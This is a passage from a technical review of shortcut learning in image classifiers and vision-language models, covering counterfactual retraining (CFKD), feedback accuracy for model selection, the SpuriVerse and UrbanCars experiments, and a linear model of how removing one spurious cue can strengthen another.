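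A model trained on about 1,600 follicles had high test accuracy. Its heatmaps didn't highlight the granulosa layers or show what the model used instead. Counterfactual images showed that it used size. To turn a primordial follicle into a growing one, the generator made it bigger without adding cells. A heatmap can't highlight size because size isn't located at any particular pixel.

In the later version of the dataset, 776 of the 1,507 follicles are small and primordial, 459 are large and growing, 155 are large and primordial, and 117 are small and growing. A rule based only on size is right 82% of the time, but it misclassifies every follicle in the last two groups. Such a rule would be especially harmful in this test because, if a chemical made growing follicles smaller without changing their stage, a classifier using it would undercount growing follicles.

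In 2023, a human teacher judged 100 edited images in each of three rounds. Afterwards, the generator turned growing follicles into primordial ones by removing granulosa cells. Bender and colleagues had no test data free of the link with size, so they could only compare the images. The 2025 figures provide the missing measurement. CFKD raised the average over the four groups from 65.9% to 83.9%.

### The teacher and the generator

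Bender and colleagues compared several teachers on Square, this time with a correlation of 0.6:

- The **oracle** compares its own label for the edited picture with the classifier's.
- A **human** sees both pictures on a web page and decides whether to keep the edit for training.
- A **mask teacher** knows where in the picture the intended feature is, and checks whether the edit changed mainly that region or the rest.
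- A **random** teacher keeps or discards edits by chance.

The first three teachers improved the classifier, and the oracle worked best. The random teacher reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance because many of the images it added were mislabeled. The 2023 version also offered a quicker form of human feedback, in which a program grouped similar edits on a map and the expert drew a box around each group of bad edits. On CelebA, this method's results were similar to those of the oracle and of a person judging one edit at a time.

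Replacing the generator can remove the benefit altogether. The generator behind the main results is SCE, which *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) introduced. Bender and colleagues ran the same procedure with three older ones:

| Generator | Square | Smiling | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 51.1% | 51.4% | 55.3% |
| SCE | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.7% |
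| FastDiME | 88.1% | 60.6% | 50.8% |
| DiME | 51.1% | 62.1% | 48.4% |
| ACE | 51.1% | 79.4% | 55.3% |

ACE nearly matched SCE on the copyright tag but achieved nothing on the other two tasks, probably because it changes as few pixels as possible. That lets it find a small tag, but not a cue that fills the background or affects the colour of the whole slide. If a generator can't change a cue, its edits won't reveal that cue to the teacher, so a round without suspicious edits is weak evidence that the classifier has no shortcut.

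### Choosing a model when the validation data share the shortcut

After several rounds, the developer must choose among the versions of the classifier, and usually picks the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set. If that set comes from the same source as the training data, it favours versions that use the shortcut, just as the company's test favoured the one-word classifier.

In a 2023 experiment on CelebA, all pictures of blond people had one brightness and all other pictures had another. As retraining continued, accuracy on data without this pattern rose while validation accuracy fell, so choosing a classifier by validation accuracy would have meant keeping the worst version.

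Bender and colleagues propose choosing by *feedback accuracy* instead. The program edits the validation pictures, and the teacher judges whether each edit changed the true class:

$$\text{feedback accuracy} = \frac{\text{edits that the teacher accepts}}{\text{all edits}}.$$

If the generator edits 200 faces and the hair colour really changes in 150, the feedback accuracy is 75%. In the CelebA experiment, feedback accuracy rose together with accuracy on the unbiased test data. On a set of bowel tissue images, both peaked in the same round, while validation accuracy peaked in a different one.

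*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that feedback accuracy approaches 100% as the classifier comes to agree with the teacher, and that this removes the shortcut only if the teacher is unbiased. If the teacher were another classifier trained on the same faces, and it also treated men as not blond, it would accept every edit that turned a blond woman into a blond man. A classifier that relied only on sex would then have a feedback accuracy of 100%.

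Even a careful human teacher can give a score that is too high. If an edit darkens the hair and also changes the sex, the teacher accepts it because the true class has changed, although the classifier may rely on both features. The score also covers only cues that the generator can alter. Real conflict examples, even a few dozen, are a useful check because they don't depend on the generator or the teacher.

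### Does the training help with cues it didn't include?

Developers can generate counterexamples only for cues that a person or program has found, so it would help if training on counterexamples for some cues also protected a model against others. Yang, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and are much larger than the classifiers discussed so far.

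They began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a misleading cue, such as an umbrella that could lead a model to answer "rainy" although the sun is shining. People agreed in 194 cases. For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The team kept the 124 cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

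They then fine-tuned two models on most of these cues and tested them on the rest. The table gives accuracy on real photographs with unseen cues and on ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama 3.2 11B, unseen cues | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, unseen cues | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary pictures | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
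| Real photographs with misleading cues | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with misleading cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated and ordinary pictures | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The generated pictures helped far more than a similar number of ordinary ones, and they helped with cues the models had not seen in training. The table can't show whether one generated picture helps more than one real photograph with a cue, because there were about ten times as many generated pictures. Each test used only about 25 photographs, but gains of around 40 points over five different splits are too large to be chance.

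Training on the generated pictures also lowered Llama's score on ordinary questions by almost 17 points and Qwen's by 14. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models had needed their shortcuts to do well. The drop may instead have come from an unbalanced training set. In every generated training picture, the cue pointed to a wrong answer, so a model could learn to avoid whatever answer the most striking object suggests. That rule would also work on the unseen cues, which point to wrong answers too, but it would fail on ordinary pictures, where an umbrella often does mean rain. Giving the company's classifier only non-urgent messages with "immediately" would be the same mistake. The team could have tested this explanation by adding pictures in which the cue points to the right answer.

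Adding a warning about misleading features to the prompt took much less work than retraining. It raised Qwen's accuracy on the real photographs with cues from 37.9% to 51.6% and did not lower its accuracy on ordinary questions.

### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Retraining can also make a classifier depend more on shortcuts that the retraining does not target. To study this, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built the UrbanCars dataset, in which a classifier must tell city cars from country cars. In the training pictures, the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. Both contradict it in only 20 of the 8,000 pictures (0.25%).

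The table shows how far accuracy in each situation was above or below accuracy on pictures with the usual mix.

| Training | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO with background labels | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO with object labels | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Edited training images (CF+F) | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
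| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

When Group DRO balanced the data for the background alone, the accuracy lost to a misleading object more than doubled, and balancing for the object alone did the same to the accuracy lost to a misleading background. Li and colleagues report the same effect for edited training images, but there the loss from a misleading background grew only from 15.3 to 16.0 points. According to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the test set has 500 pictures. In about 125 of them, only the background is misleading, so the increase is about one picture.

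The evidence from ordinary photographs is also thin. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a standard image collection, carry a Chinese watermark, and classifiers use it to recognise cartons. Adding a watermark to the test pictures raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points after ordinary training, and by 36 points after training with altered textures or altered backgrounds. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 cartons, so the six-point difference amounts to three photographs.

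*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives clearer evidence that image edits can shift the problem, and explains why. In a simplified linear model, a feature that matches the label with probability $p$ has strength $s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The classifier adds the strengths of the features that point to the correct label, subtracts the strengths of those that point away from it, and is right if the total is positive. Edits that vary a shortcut at random remove it from the sum.

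Suppose a car's shape matches its type 90% of the time, a strength of 2.2, and the background and the object each match the type 95% of the time, a strength of 2.9.

| | Only the background misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 2.2 − 2.9 + 2.9 = 2.2 | 2.2 − 2.9 − 2.9 = −3.6 |
| Edits to the object | 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 | 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 |
| Edits to both | 2.2 | 2.2 |

After edits to the object alone, the classifier misclassifies the pictures in the first column, because the object had been cancelling the misleading background. The lowest total still rises, from −3.6 to −0.7. Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as edits cover more shortcuts, even when some groups get worse. Group DRO's results on UrbanCars fit this pattern, since the loss when both cues mislead shrank each time.

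Alavi then fine-tuned a network on Waterbirds pictures with a watermark added as a second cue, using exact edits that replaced the background or the watermark. Training with background edits lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Training with watermark edits lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with background edits, to 85.8% with watermark edits, and to 98.2% with both.

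An untreated shortcut also makes labelling errors more harmful. Suppose the intended feature predicts the class correctly 99% of the time and one remaining shortcut does so 95% of the time. In Alavi's linear model, the classifier then fails on its worst group once about 4% of the accepted edits have changed the true class unnoticed. With no shortcut left, that threshold would be almost 50%. The accuracy of deep networks fell more gradually, but in the Waterbirds experiment that edited only the background, worst-group accuracy dropped from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits had this error.

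Li and colleagues' own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit and combines their outputs based on the kind of change a new image seems to contain. It lost the least accuracy when both cues were misleading, but it requires a list of the shortcuts in advance. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that tests for known shortcuts can't show whether a model has started relying on an unknown one.

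CFKD might avoid this problem because each round edits whatever the current classifier relies on. Bender and colleagues say it handles several shortcuts, but each of their five comparisons measures only one shortcut. Alavi's procedure, which also works in rounds, offers some support for this idea. In one run, it detected the watermark only in the second round, after edits had dealt with the background.

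That procedure looks for features that the classifier's errors have in common, edits those features, and retrains the classifier on the edited images that change its output. It also allows a direct comparison between exact edits and edits by an image generator. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
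| With generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |
| With exact edits | 93.5% | 94.1% | not available |
| Last-layer retraining with group labels | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |

Generated edits helped on two of the three datasets, but much less than exact edits did. They rarely damaged the main object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits had changed the background. On CelebA, the checks rejected the edits the classifier needed, those that changed a person's sex, and two of the three runs ended with no usable edits.
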